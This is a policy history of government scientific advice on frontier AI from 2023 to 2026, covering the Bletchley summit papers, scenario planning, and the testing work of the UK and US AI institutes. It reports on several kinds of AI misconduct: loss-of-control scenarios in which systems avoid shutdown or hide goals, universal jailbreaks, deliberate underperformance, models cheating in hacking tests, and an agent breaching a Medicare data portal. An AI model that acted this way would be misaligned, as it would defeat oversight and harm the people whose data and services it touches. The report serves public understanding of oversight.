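| Matt Collins | Deputy National Security Adviser |
| Alex van Someren | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Family doctor and chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |
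| Matt Clifford (vice-chair) | Investor and Sunak's joint representative for the coming AI summit |

Three of the board's seven members were security officials, who could compare what researchers feared with what spies and hackers were doing. Stokes-Lampard could speak for doctors, but no member ran a bank, a power grid or a telephone network.

Hogarth measured the taskforce's progress by its researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI. The department's one researcher had three years, and 11 weeks later the team had more than 50. This was fast hiring for a government, but it is little evidence of the quality of the advice, and the September report contained no test results.

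### The papers of October 2023

On 25 October, a week before the summit, the government published three papers for the people attending. None of them was government policy.

The main discussion paper covered the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, especially misuse, harm to society and loss of control. The outside reviewers listed by the UK Government (2023) included Bengio and Christiano, but also Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The law firm Wiggin summarised two ways people might lose control. They might hand decisions to AI and then find it too expensive to put humans back in charge, or future systems might acquire unintended goals and work to reduce human control, for instance by manipulating people. The first does not require malicious or highly intelligent AI, and a company that has dismissed everyone who could do a job by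 hand has already partly lost control in this way. Because the experts disagreed about how large the risks were, the paper mainly concluded that the risks needed more research.

The Government Office for Science wrote the second paper, which the UK Government published as *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), after consulting more than 50 experts between April and September. The experts' estimates of when an early form of general AI would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never. Giving this range was more honest than the confident forecast from President Obama's advisers, but it was too wide for a minister to plan around.

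On human extinction, the office found "insufficient evidence to rule out" a threat, and added that many experts thought it very unlikely. That wording is weak, since there is insufficient evidence to rule out a great many things, and the office gave no probability. It was more helpful on how a catastrophe might happen. An AI system would have to gain control over something important, such as weapons or financial systems, and then defeat people's attempts to stop it. The office described three routes:

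- **Misalignment:** a highly independent system pursues its goals in a way that harms people and avoids being switched off.
- **Single point of failure:** one company pulls so far ahead that its model controls several essential systems, or underlies the models that do, and they then fail in unexpected ways.
- **Overreliance:** people give AI more and more control over essential systems that they do not fully understand, until they can no longer take it back.

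The last two are extreme forms of infrastructure dependence. The office also described a milder and more likely version, in which many products rely on a few closed models and a safety flaw or hidden bias in one model spreads to every product built on it.

The paper also said that the companies needed investors and users, and that these incentives were "highly likely to influence the public and private statements from industry figures". Three of those figures had briefed the prime minister five months earlier.

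The third paper, the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, drew partly on intelligence assessments. Its analysts judged it "unlikely", meaning 25% to 35% on the Probability Yardstick, that generative AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025. This was right only if "fully" is taken literally, because in 2025 Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. The analysts also thought it "highly unlikely" that open models would overtake the best commercial ones by 2025, which was correct.

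The analysts were much vaguer about infrastructure. They wrote that careless use of AI by a large organisation "could" lead to cascading failures, and that essential services "may" come to rely on fragile supply chains that a few firms control. Both warnings were sound, but neither included a probability or an estimate of how many organisations might fail together. The analysts also did not rate their confidence in any of their judgements. A minister could see roughly how likely automated hacking was, but could not compare that with the danger of depending on one supplier.

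### Five scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science used scenarios to help ministers plan despite the experts' disagreement. A scenario is a plausible story about the future, not a forecast. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024) describes the method in more detail, but the government did not publish it until April 2025.

The office began with five critical uncertainties, which are questions that matter a great deal and that nobody can yet answer:

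1. How capable will AI become?
2. Who will own it and have access to it?
3. How safe will it be?
4. How widely will people use it?
5. How well will countries cooperate?

It gave each question two extreme answers, which produced 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team then checked every answer against every other and removed combinations that made little sense. Experts thought, for example, that wide use fitted well with safe systems, because businesses avoid products they distrust. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five that were most varied and informative.

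The table gives the office's scores, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and what each scenario implied for infrastructure and for reliance on a few firms.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation | Infrastructure and reliance on a few firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Open models escape the big firms' control; attacks on infrastructure become more frequent and severe |
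| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Technology giants control the data and computing power; many businesses automate with their systems |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Many suppliers, some in authoritarian states; fraud and cyberattacks start to overwhelm organisations |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | One firm's system may be general AI, and society may come to depend on it |
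| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Big firms still lead, but slow progress lets smaller ones catch up; little dependence |

Suppose a health minister wants hospitals to sort emergency patients with one company's AI model. In the Knife's Edge scenario, the model works very well, but nobody can test it in every situation and staff forget how to manage without it. In the Wild West scenario, other suppliers are available, but criminals constantly attack the hospitals. If AI disappoints, the model makes mistakes that nurses have to catch. A plan that keeps nurses in practice and lets hospitals change supplier would help in all three scenarios, and the minister can see this without knowing which one is coming.

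The experts did not choose the scenarios for their likelihood, so it would be wrong to give each a 20% chance. The office left out any new action by the British government so that officials could test their own ideas, and it deliberately left out any mostly positive future. It admitted that it had worked quickly to be ready for the summit and might have missed some evidence.

### How the scenarios compare with 2026

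In June 2026 the Government Office for Science, working with AISI and the science department, replaced its 2023 scenarios with *AI Scenarios 2030*. *AI Scenarios 2030* cites measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In March 2024 the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, succeeding around half the time. By February 2026 they could do the same with tasks that take a person 12 hours. In 2023 the office had described AI agents that often got stuck in a loop, and its scenarios placed highly independent agents in the late 2020s, but they arrived several years early.

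The method also produced a mistake about access. Because it started from extremes, every scenario scored either 1 or 5 for access, with AI either in a few hands or available to almost everyone. In 2026 both were partly true. A few American companies had the strongest models, while open models, the best of them Chinese, were about three months behind. A government therefore had to worry both about its dependence on a handful of firms and about criminals with powerful free tools. None of the five scenarios fully combined these problems.

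The warnings about concentration proved largely accurate. The 2026 report puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 92% and Taiwan's share of the production of the most advanced chips at over 90%. Business use had grown more slowly than capability, and only about one in four British firms used AI.

The office changed its mind most about safety. In 2023 it gave the Knife's Edge scenario a safety score of 4, although testers in that story could not tell whether the AI was hiding something. The 2026 successor, Take-Off, scores 1, and its AI systems have concealed goals and significant control over critical systems. The office now wrote that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms, without government intervention", a firmer statement than saying such harms could not be ruled out. It also paid more attention to dependence on foreign countries. In one new scenario, most regions outside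 the United States and Europe run on Chinese AI, and in another, Britain relies more heavily on the United States.

### The Bletchley summit and the safety institutes

Sunak's summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its agenda included the misuse of frontier AI for harms such as cyberattacks, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety and agreed to an international review of the scientific evidence, which Britain asked Bengio to chair. A smaller group of governments and leading companies backed government testing of new models, with the companies taking part voluntarily.

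Britain turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now AISI. Its priorities were to test advanced models, do basic safety research and share information, according to techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*. AISI's *Fourth progress report* says Bengio, Keast-Butler and Collins stayed on as advisers. The Biden administration announced an American institute during the summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body. Both governments now had a permanent body that could check what companies told them.

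### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed his order on AI on 30 October, two days before the summit. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) describes the months of meetings behind it. PCAST focused on AI at two meetings, and the cabinet discussed it at two of its own. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard software that could copy a voice from three seconds of sound. Reed and Biden also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI. Biden's last review of the order in the Oval Office was due to take 30 minutes and took 70.

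Boak and O'Brien report that the fakes led Biden to make the labelling of AI-generated content a priority. They were vivid evidence of one harm because a president can hear a cloned voice. Nobody can demonstrate a risk such as ten banks depending on the same supplier in that way.

The order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report to the government on their most powerful models. They had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set another threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 7,900 years to do that many, and 30,000 such chips would take a little over three months:

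10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 30,000) ≈ 8.3 million seconds ≈ 96 days

Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about a fifth of the threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations.

Computing power is easy to measure before training ends, so it is a practical trigger for early warning. But it is a poor guide to how much a country depends on a model, because a smaller model running in every hospital would have fallen below the threshold.

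Other parts of the order dealt with critical infrastructure. Within 90 days, and at least once a year after that, the agencies responsible for sectors such as energy and finance had to assess how AI could make their systems more vulnerable to failure or attack. They sent the results to the Department of Homeland Security, whose cybersecurity agency was to look for risks that crossed sectors, a sensible way to find suppliers that several sectors shared. The Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for banks on AI and cybersecurity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

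### Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and human-rights groups, sent Sunak an open letter. They objected that big technology companies dominated the event and that it gave too little attention to people AI was already harming, such as workers fired by an algorithm or loan applicants wrongly rejected by one.

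The Government Office for Science had answered part of this criticism in *Future risks of frontier AI*. It called the importance of dealing with present risks "very substantial", and said it had not covered them in detail because other good reports already did. It also argued that work on today's harms would prepare governments for later ones, and that neglecting clear near-term risks for the sake of unpredictable ones "would be inefficient". The office thus conceded a good deal to the critics, but it addressed only which subjects the government studied. Much of the complaint was about who got to speak to the prime minister, whose three named guests on 24 May all ran AI companies.

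The objection is much less convincing for the United States. On 4 May, Harris named civil rights and privacy among the dangers in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (2023). In June, Biden met critics such as Buolamwini for up to an hour and a half. Labour and civil-rights groups also pressed the White House while it drafted the executive order, which covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights.

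Neither camp gave much attention to dependence on shared suppliers. The official accounts of the three meetings mention bias, disinformation, national security and, in London, the survival of humanity. None mentions what would happen to hospitals or banks if an AI system they all relied on stopped working.

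## 2024 and 2025: testing institutes become advisers in Britain and the United States

In early 2024 Britain's new AI Safety Institute (AISI) began testing leading companies' models before their release, as the companies had agreed at Bletchley, according to an AISI progress report. But the testers needed each developer's permission to see its model.

### How a test becomes advice

Companies already test their own models, but the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives two reasons for governments to test them too. Companies' tests follow no common standard, and only governments have the secret knowledge that national security tests require. A company may not know, for example, at which step in making a weapon terrorists have failed in the past.

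AISI cannot test every model, so it chooses mainly by how much computing power was used to train a model and how widely it will be available (AI Safety Institute, 2024). The developer then gives AISI remote access. According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, testers need a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse requests, as well as the version the public will get. Refusals hide what the model can do, and a determined attacker may find a way round them. The testers also want to talk to the company's own staff, who know best how to get good results from the model.

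AISI uses four kinds of test:

| Test | What the testers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated questions | Put hundreds of questions to the model and have another AI mark the answers by an expert's scheme | Unlike real use |
| Agent tests | Give the model software tools and a task with many steps, such as finding a hidden piece of text on a target computer | Often simpler than the real task |
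| Expert red-teaming | Ask specialists to extract dangerous help or break the safeguards | Slow; experts usually try each scenario only once |
| Human uplift studies | Compare people who have the AI with people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine | Slowest, and needs careful design |

AISI starts with the quickest tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and writing. A worrying result adds another week or two of manual work, and a large jump in capability adds several more weeks. If a company allows only two weeks before release, AISI therefore cannot run the studies that would best show whether real people could misuse the model. To save time, AISI writes down its methods and outlines its report before the model arrives, which also makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

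In 2024 the British and American institutes ran separate tests on o1, an OpenAI model, covering biology, hacking, and software and AI development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They gave OpenAI their findings before it released the model on 5 December, according to NIST, the American institute's parent body. The institutes published the findings on 18 December. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its safety report on o1 but did not include the results.

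AISI keeps some of its methods from developers too, in case they tune a model to pass its tests. It does not certify any model as safe, and the company decides whether to release it.

The last step is advising government. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the findings inform both policy and work with national security agencies and other countries. AISI has published detailed accounts of its tests but much less about the summaries that ministers read, so outsiders cannot check whether those summaries keep the warnings about weak evidence.

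In August 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer appointed Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, as his AI adviser, which gave him direct access to someone who helped run the institute's tests. She reported to him and to the science secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. Her predecessor, Matt Clifford, who stepped down that June, was an investor (Data Centre Review's *Former OpenAI executive Jade Leung named as Prime Minister’s AI adviser*).

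### What companies agree to and what the law requires

British law does not require a company to let AISI test a model. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, point out that Britain set up an institute to monitor frontier AI but, unlike the European Union, did not regulate its development. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to regulate it but had not done so a year later. Asked about compulsory safety assessments in April 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that most AI should be regulated where people use it, and that AISI's role was to build evidence.

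A company can therefore refuse access, grant it late or ignore the results. In the House of Lords, a peer complained that Anthropic had launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos, even though AISI had already found ways round their safeguards. The peer wanted AISI to have a legal power to delay a release. The minister replied that AISI had tested the models before launch and that the government had advised British companies about the risks. That advice may have helped the companies prepare, but it gave the government no control over the release.

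The voluntary system may let engineers speak more freely, because the testers cannot punish their employer, and it let AISI begin testing within months, far sooner than Parliament could have passed a law. But it is least reliable when a test result threatens an expensive launch, which is when the government most needs it.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the results of their own safety tests on the most powerful models. Testing by the US AI Safety Institute was voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to allow it in August 2024. After President Trump revoked the order, no federal law required companies to report their results or let the institute test their models. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

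### The Gladstone report

In November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the State Department hired Gladstone AI to advise it on catastrophic risks under a $250,000 contract. The four-person company had been briefing officials on AI. Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people, including staff at leading AI companies, and released its report, *Defense in Depth*, in March 2024. The report compared the possible effect of advanced AI on global security to that of nuclear weapons. It recommended that Congress cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model and consider banning the publication of powerful models' inner workings.

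Much of the evidence came from interviews. CNN reported that Gladstone had privately asked technical staff to estimate the chance of an AI incident in 2024 with "global and irreversible effects", and that their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. No such incident occurred, but that is only weak evidence against the estimates, since an event with a 10% chance usually does not happen. The bigger problem is that people who agree to discuss catastrophe in private are probably more worried than their colleagues. Gladstone acknowledged that the estimates were informal and likely biased.

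The State Department said the report did not represent the government's views, and the Biden administration did not take up the cap. Gladstone had no formal route to the president.

### Who could brief the president

In February 2024 PCAST, the president's outside council, sent Biden *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience*, on how to keep power, water and other services running when the computers behind them fail. The council wanted each sector to define the minimum service it must maintain in a crisis. It also proposed a national observatory to map the dependencies between systems, such as ten banks relying on one supplier. The two members who led the work, Eric Horvitz and Phil Venables, knew the subject well, but they worked for Microsoft and Google, which sell the cloud services that many of these sectors use.

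In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security set up a board to advise its secretary on AI in critical infrastructure. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google were among its members.

Biden gave the US AI Safety Institute its own reporting channel to the White House in a national security memorandum of 24 October 2024. He asked the institute to try to test at least two frontier models before release, and to send him a report at least once a year through the national security adviser. In the report, the institute had to summarise its findings, judge whether the models needed further protections, and assess how good the tests were. The assessment of the tests resembles the confidence rating that British intelligence analysts give.

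The first report was due within 270 days, by 21 July 2025, six months into Trump's second term. It is not publicly known whether he received one.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the requirement for annual assessments of AI's risks to essential services. The Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships on its advisory committees the same week. On 23 January Trump ordered his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to produce a new AI plan. The science adviser was Michael Kratsios, a former executive at the AI data company Scale AI, and the AI and crypto adviser was David Sacks, a venture capitalist.

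Trump also replaced Biden's PCAST that day with a new council of up to 24 members, led by Kratsios and Sacks. Although the council was meant to provide outside expertise, its only members for the first 14 months were these two men, who already worked for Trump. Most of the members he added in March 2026 ran or invested in technology companies, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Biden's council had included many university scientists. The new members could tell the president a great deal about chips and data centres, but several of them sold products that the country was coming to depend on.

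In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the testing institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety" from its name. CAISI kept its voluntary agreements and its work on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also gave it the tasks of looking for hidden flaws and foreign influence in other countries' models and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American companies abroad. The second task was hard to reconcile with testing, because CAISI now had to defend the commercial interests of the companies whose models it examined.

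| Period | People with regular access to the president on AI | Route for the testing institute's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Arati Prabhakar (OSTP), Jake Sullivan (national security adviser), Bruce Reed (deputy chief of staff), PCAST | Through the commerce secretary |
| October 2024 to January 2025 | The same | A yearly report through the national security adviser, none yet due |
| January to June 2025 | Kratsios, Sacks, and the national security adviser (Mike Waltz, then Marco Rubio) | Through Lutnick; the fate of the yearly report is unknown |
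| From June 2025 | Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio; other PCAST members from March 2026 | CAISI, through Lutnick |

Company heads could also ask to see the president at any time, as they had in 2023.

### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

Britain had renamed its institute four months before the Americans renamed theirs. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also argued that Britain had to deal with these risks to enjoy the benefits of AI.

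Kyle set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, and told AISI to test important models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Including open models made the institute slightly less reliant on developers' goodwill, since anyone can download and test them. But he ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, objected strongly to the exclusion of bias and warned that a range of harms would go unaddressed. AISI's own researchers had found an example of such bias in their early work, when they asked a language model for career advice for a teenager who liked French and history. The model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the teenager's parents were affluent. When they were less well off, it suggested this 13% of the time and usually recommended becoming a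 historian instead. A model that gives such advice to millions of people could do widespread harm even without an attacker.

Before the critics objected, Kyle had already said that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, naming a competition for ways to reduce discrimination and work on helping businesses adopt AI responsibly. Neither was set up to examine frontier models before release, so the critics had a point. In the government's favour, a small institute cannot study everything, and weapons tests need secret knowledge that universities lack.

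The change was narrower than the new name suggested. AISI kept studying political persuasion, people's emotional dependence on chatbots, and how people might lose control of AI. In his letter, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger could come from the models themselves.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025, the renamed AI Security Institute published its first overview of two years of testing, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers more than 30 AI systems. The testers normally gave each model ten attempts at every task, then averaged its success rates across tasks.

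| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success at hacking tasks suited to someone with under a year's experience | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Success at software tasks that take a person over an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% in mid-2025 |
| Success at simplified tasks needed for an AI to copy itself | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% by summer 2025 |
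| Advice on biology experiments that have gone wrong | Worse than human experts until mid-2024 | Scores almost 90% higher than experts' in 2025 |
| Expert time needed to break the safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

In 2025 a model also completed a type of hacking task that normally requires a person with ten years' experience. These averages came from self-contained tasks. In a replica network where an attacker had to complete many steps in a row, most models managed the easiest step but seldom the next two.

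The biology results included an uplift study in which people without scientific training tried to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, which is odds of 1 to 9, the model group's odds would be 4.7 to 9, or a chance of about 34%. That is a large increase, but smaller than the 4.7-fold rise in chance that a minister could easily take the figure to mean. Writing a plan is also only one part of laboratory work.

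AISI found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it tested. The best defences now took much longer to break, but mainly for biological misuse. More capable models were not much harder to break. Differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and the effort a company had put into its defences mattered far more. This is useful to a minister because it means pressure on companies could work.

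On loss of control, AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that a model had deliberately done badly to hide its abilities. It found none, but noted that its search might miss subtle cases. Models could underperform deliberately when told to.

The institute devoted only one page of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* to critical infrastructure. It examined over 1,000 public connectors, which are software that lets AI models use outside financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let an AI move money or trade rather than only read data. This is an early sign of dependence, but it shows only what the software permits and not how many banks use it. The report does not estimate how many organisations would fail together if one model failed.

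Its best evidence on that question came from a much less serious setting, an outage at Character.AI, an AI companion service. During the outage, users posted on the service's forum at about 30 times the normal rate, and many described anxiety or lost sleep. AISI presented this as evidence of emotional dependence, but it is also a small example of many people losing the same AI at once.

AISI also did not name the models in the report, so readers cannot tell which company had the weakest safeguards. It said it might have underestimated what models can do, partly because it often lacked the access needed to retrain them for a task. Outside estimates put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. That gap gives a government some idea of how long it has to prepare before criminals can run an equally capable model without safeguards. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute put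 the gap at four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

### How fast the length of tasks is growing

Success rates are hard to compare once models pass most of a test, so AISI also measures how long a task a model can complete, an approach METR developed. Testers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, see which tasks the model can do, and calculate the length at which it would still succeed, say, 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes of human time for hacking tasks, though the model itself might need much less.

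The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or roughly every five. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of 2^(12/*d*):

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

At that rate, a 16-minute limit would rise to about 94 minutes a year later. Rounding the doubling time to five months gives yearly growth of about 5.3 times (2^(12/5)). Over two years, the rounded figure gives growth of about 28 times, rather than 34.

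| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The Lyptus figure comes from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* and uses a success rate of 50%. Three groups using different tasks agree that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles in about four to six months. AISI's own estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. The revision from eight months matters more for a minister, because someone who had planned in November 2025 for tasks to become about three times as long in a year heard a few months later that the figure was nearly six times.

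Even a precise growth rate would not show a minister how a model would fare against a hospital with alert security staff, or how many hospitals share the same weakness. A task that is six times as long is not six times as dangerous, and some tasks that are quick for people are hard for AI, while some slow ones are easy. AISI's tasks were also self-contained and covered only some of the skills that a real attack needs.

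The tasks were also becoming too easy to measure the newest models. The longest would take a person 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed nearly all of those six, so AISI could not determine the models' limits or whether a faster trend had begun. AISI had also restricted how much text a model could process on each task, to keep results comparable over time. Without that restriction, models succeeded too often for AISI to make the calculation.

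The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026, according to summaries in its *Updates on AISI's work*, that raising such limits changes how fast AI appears to be advancing, and that it had found models cheating in all its hacking tests. The limits make models look weaker than they are, while undetected cheating would make them look stronger. A good briefing would give the doubling time as a rough guide to the speed of change and not use it to predict when any particular danger will arrive.

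### What the Chief Scientific Adviser has done

Little of Angela McLean's advice on AI as Government Chief Scientific Adviser is public. The clearest evidence of it is the June 2026 AI scenarios. In her foreword, she hoped that departments would use them as "a shared baseline for cross-government thinking" (Government Office for Science). Officials are also asked in the report to work out what they would need to measure to know which scenario was unfolding, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

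The Council for Science and Technology, which McLean co-chairs, has advised the government on building an AI chip design industry in Britain. The advice is directly relevant to the country's reliance on foreign suppliers.

Other documents suggest that she was not central to the testing work. The advisory board of AISI's predecessor had a place for the Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security but not for her. In his 2025 letter, Kyle named the defence science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and an AI security research laboratory among AISI's partners, but did not mention the Government Office for Science. The prime minister's personal adviser on AI came from AISI. In July 2026, Burnham chose McLean's predecessor, Patrick Vallance, to lead his AI Taskforce and report directly to him (Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*).

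Judging by the documents, AISI tells ministers what today's models can do, and McLean's office helps departments plan for several possible futures. The two have cooperated, with AISI contributing to the 2026 scenarios. No published letter or minute shows McLean briefing a prime minister on a particular model or questioning one of AISI's findings. She may well have done both without a public record, because a chief adviser's advice is normally private.

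Parliament has had trouble finding out more from AISI itself. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting had still not been confirmed after almost two months.

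## 2018 to 2026: advice in other countries and the shared international reports

Most governments have nothing like Britain's AISI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Leaders in these countries learn about AI from professors, advisory councils and, increasingly, reports that many countries produce together. China has the expertise, but outsiders can see very little of how its leaders use it.

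### China's Politburo study sessions

The Politburo, the group of about 25 people at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, meets every month or two to study a subject. It had held 144 of these sessions by October 2020, on topics including climate change, banking and Marxism, according to *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021). Each session lasts about two hours and covers a topic that the general secretary considers a priority, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. An invited expert lectures and suggests policies, the members discuss them, and Xi Jinping gives a speech. Xinhua, the state news agency, then publishes an account.

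Two sessions have dealt with AI. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University who also advised the government on its AI plan, lectured at the first on 31 October 2018. Zheng Nanning, an expert on pattern recognition at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at the second on 25 April 2025.

Xi told the 2018 session that China needed a firm grasp of AI's core technologies, the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP reported. He also asked officials to study and prevent the risks of AI and to keep it safe and controllable. In 2025 he went further on both subjects. He said that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. He also wanted China to overcome its difficulties with high-end chips and foundational software, China Daily reported. American restrictions on chip sales, by then two and a half years old, were already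 hurting China because it depended on foreign suppliers.

Xi had much the same concern as the American commission on AI and national security, which in 2021 worried about relying on chips from Taiwan. Neither gave much attention to dependence on companies at home. In the published account of the 2025 session, Xi did not discuss what would happen if many Chinese hospitals or banks relied on one Chinese model.

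It is unclear how far the lectures influence policy. The scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), wrote that the sessions also send signals to lower officials, build consensus among leaders and improve their image. The 2018 lecture came more than a year after the government published its national AI plan, so it cannot have been the basis for that plan. The signals do seem to work, because after the 2025 session, according to Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI*, provincial leaders hurried to show that they shared Xi's priorities.

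DigiChina's *Forum* points out that Xinhua's report is the fullest public account of each session. The report on Zheng's session, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says only that he explained the topic and made suggestions. Outsiders do not know what he suggested, what the members asked or whether anybody disagreed. They also do not know whether Gao raised the dangers of very powerful AI in 2018, although he co-wrote a 2021 paper on that subject. Analysts therefore look for small clues. Sinocism, another newsletter, noted that He Weidong, a senior general and Politburo member, was missing from the 2025 video, and took this as a sign that he was in political trouble.

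Burnham had the AISI's letter of advice published, but the discussion that followed stayed private. In China, the public can read the leader's conclusions but not the advice.

### Australia, India and Canada

Australia's science minister, Ed Husic, asked for a report on generative AI in February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT. The National Science and Technology Council commissioned it, and it was delivered in March. The resulting *Rapid Response Information Report* (2023) from Australia's Chief Scientist covered the opportunities and risks over two, five and ten years, and what other advanced economies were doing about them. Cathy Foley, then Chief Scientist, told Public Spectrum that she handled such requests by asking the best researchers for a very brief answer, "1500 words flat", and leaving the government to do what it wanted with it.

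Husic had the report for about two months before the public did. ATSE's *Learned Academies deliver Rapid Response Information Report on Generative AI* (2023) says it came out on 1 June with a government discussion paper. The report warned that a few mostly American companies controlled the resources needed for generative AI, and that Australia had little capacity to build large models itself. Australian ministers had this written warning before Harris or Sunak met the heads of the AI companies. But the report had to rely on published research, because Australia had no body that could test a model.

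The Australian government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, to start work early the next year. An institute can examine the models it receives, but it may not hear about an accident inside a company. The government learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June.

India's Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Sood, chaired an advisory group on how to govern AI. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist in Chennai, drafted guidelines that the government published in November 2025. They recommended relying on existing laws for now and creating an expert committee to advise on new risks. Little of what Sood has told the prime minister about frontier models is public.

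Canada has had an Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence since 2019 and a safety institute since 2024. In 2025 the government added a smaller group, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, to advise it on AI risks. As in India, the public can see who the advisers are but not much of their advice on particular models.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union gave scientific advisers a formal role in enforcing its AI Act, passed in 2024, which sets rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules with advice from a panel of up to 60 independent experts, which the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), members may not have conflicts of interest with AI companies, must keep company information confidential and must publish a declaration of their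 interests. The Commission says most members work in universities. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on catastrophic risks.

The panel has two unusual powers:

- **Qualified alert:** a simple majority, or 31 of the 60 members if all vote, can formally warn the AI Office about a model. They need reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model "with systemic risk".
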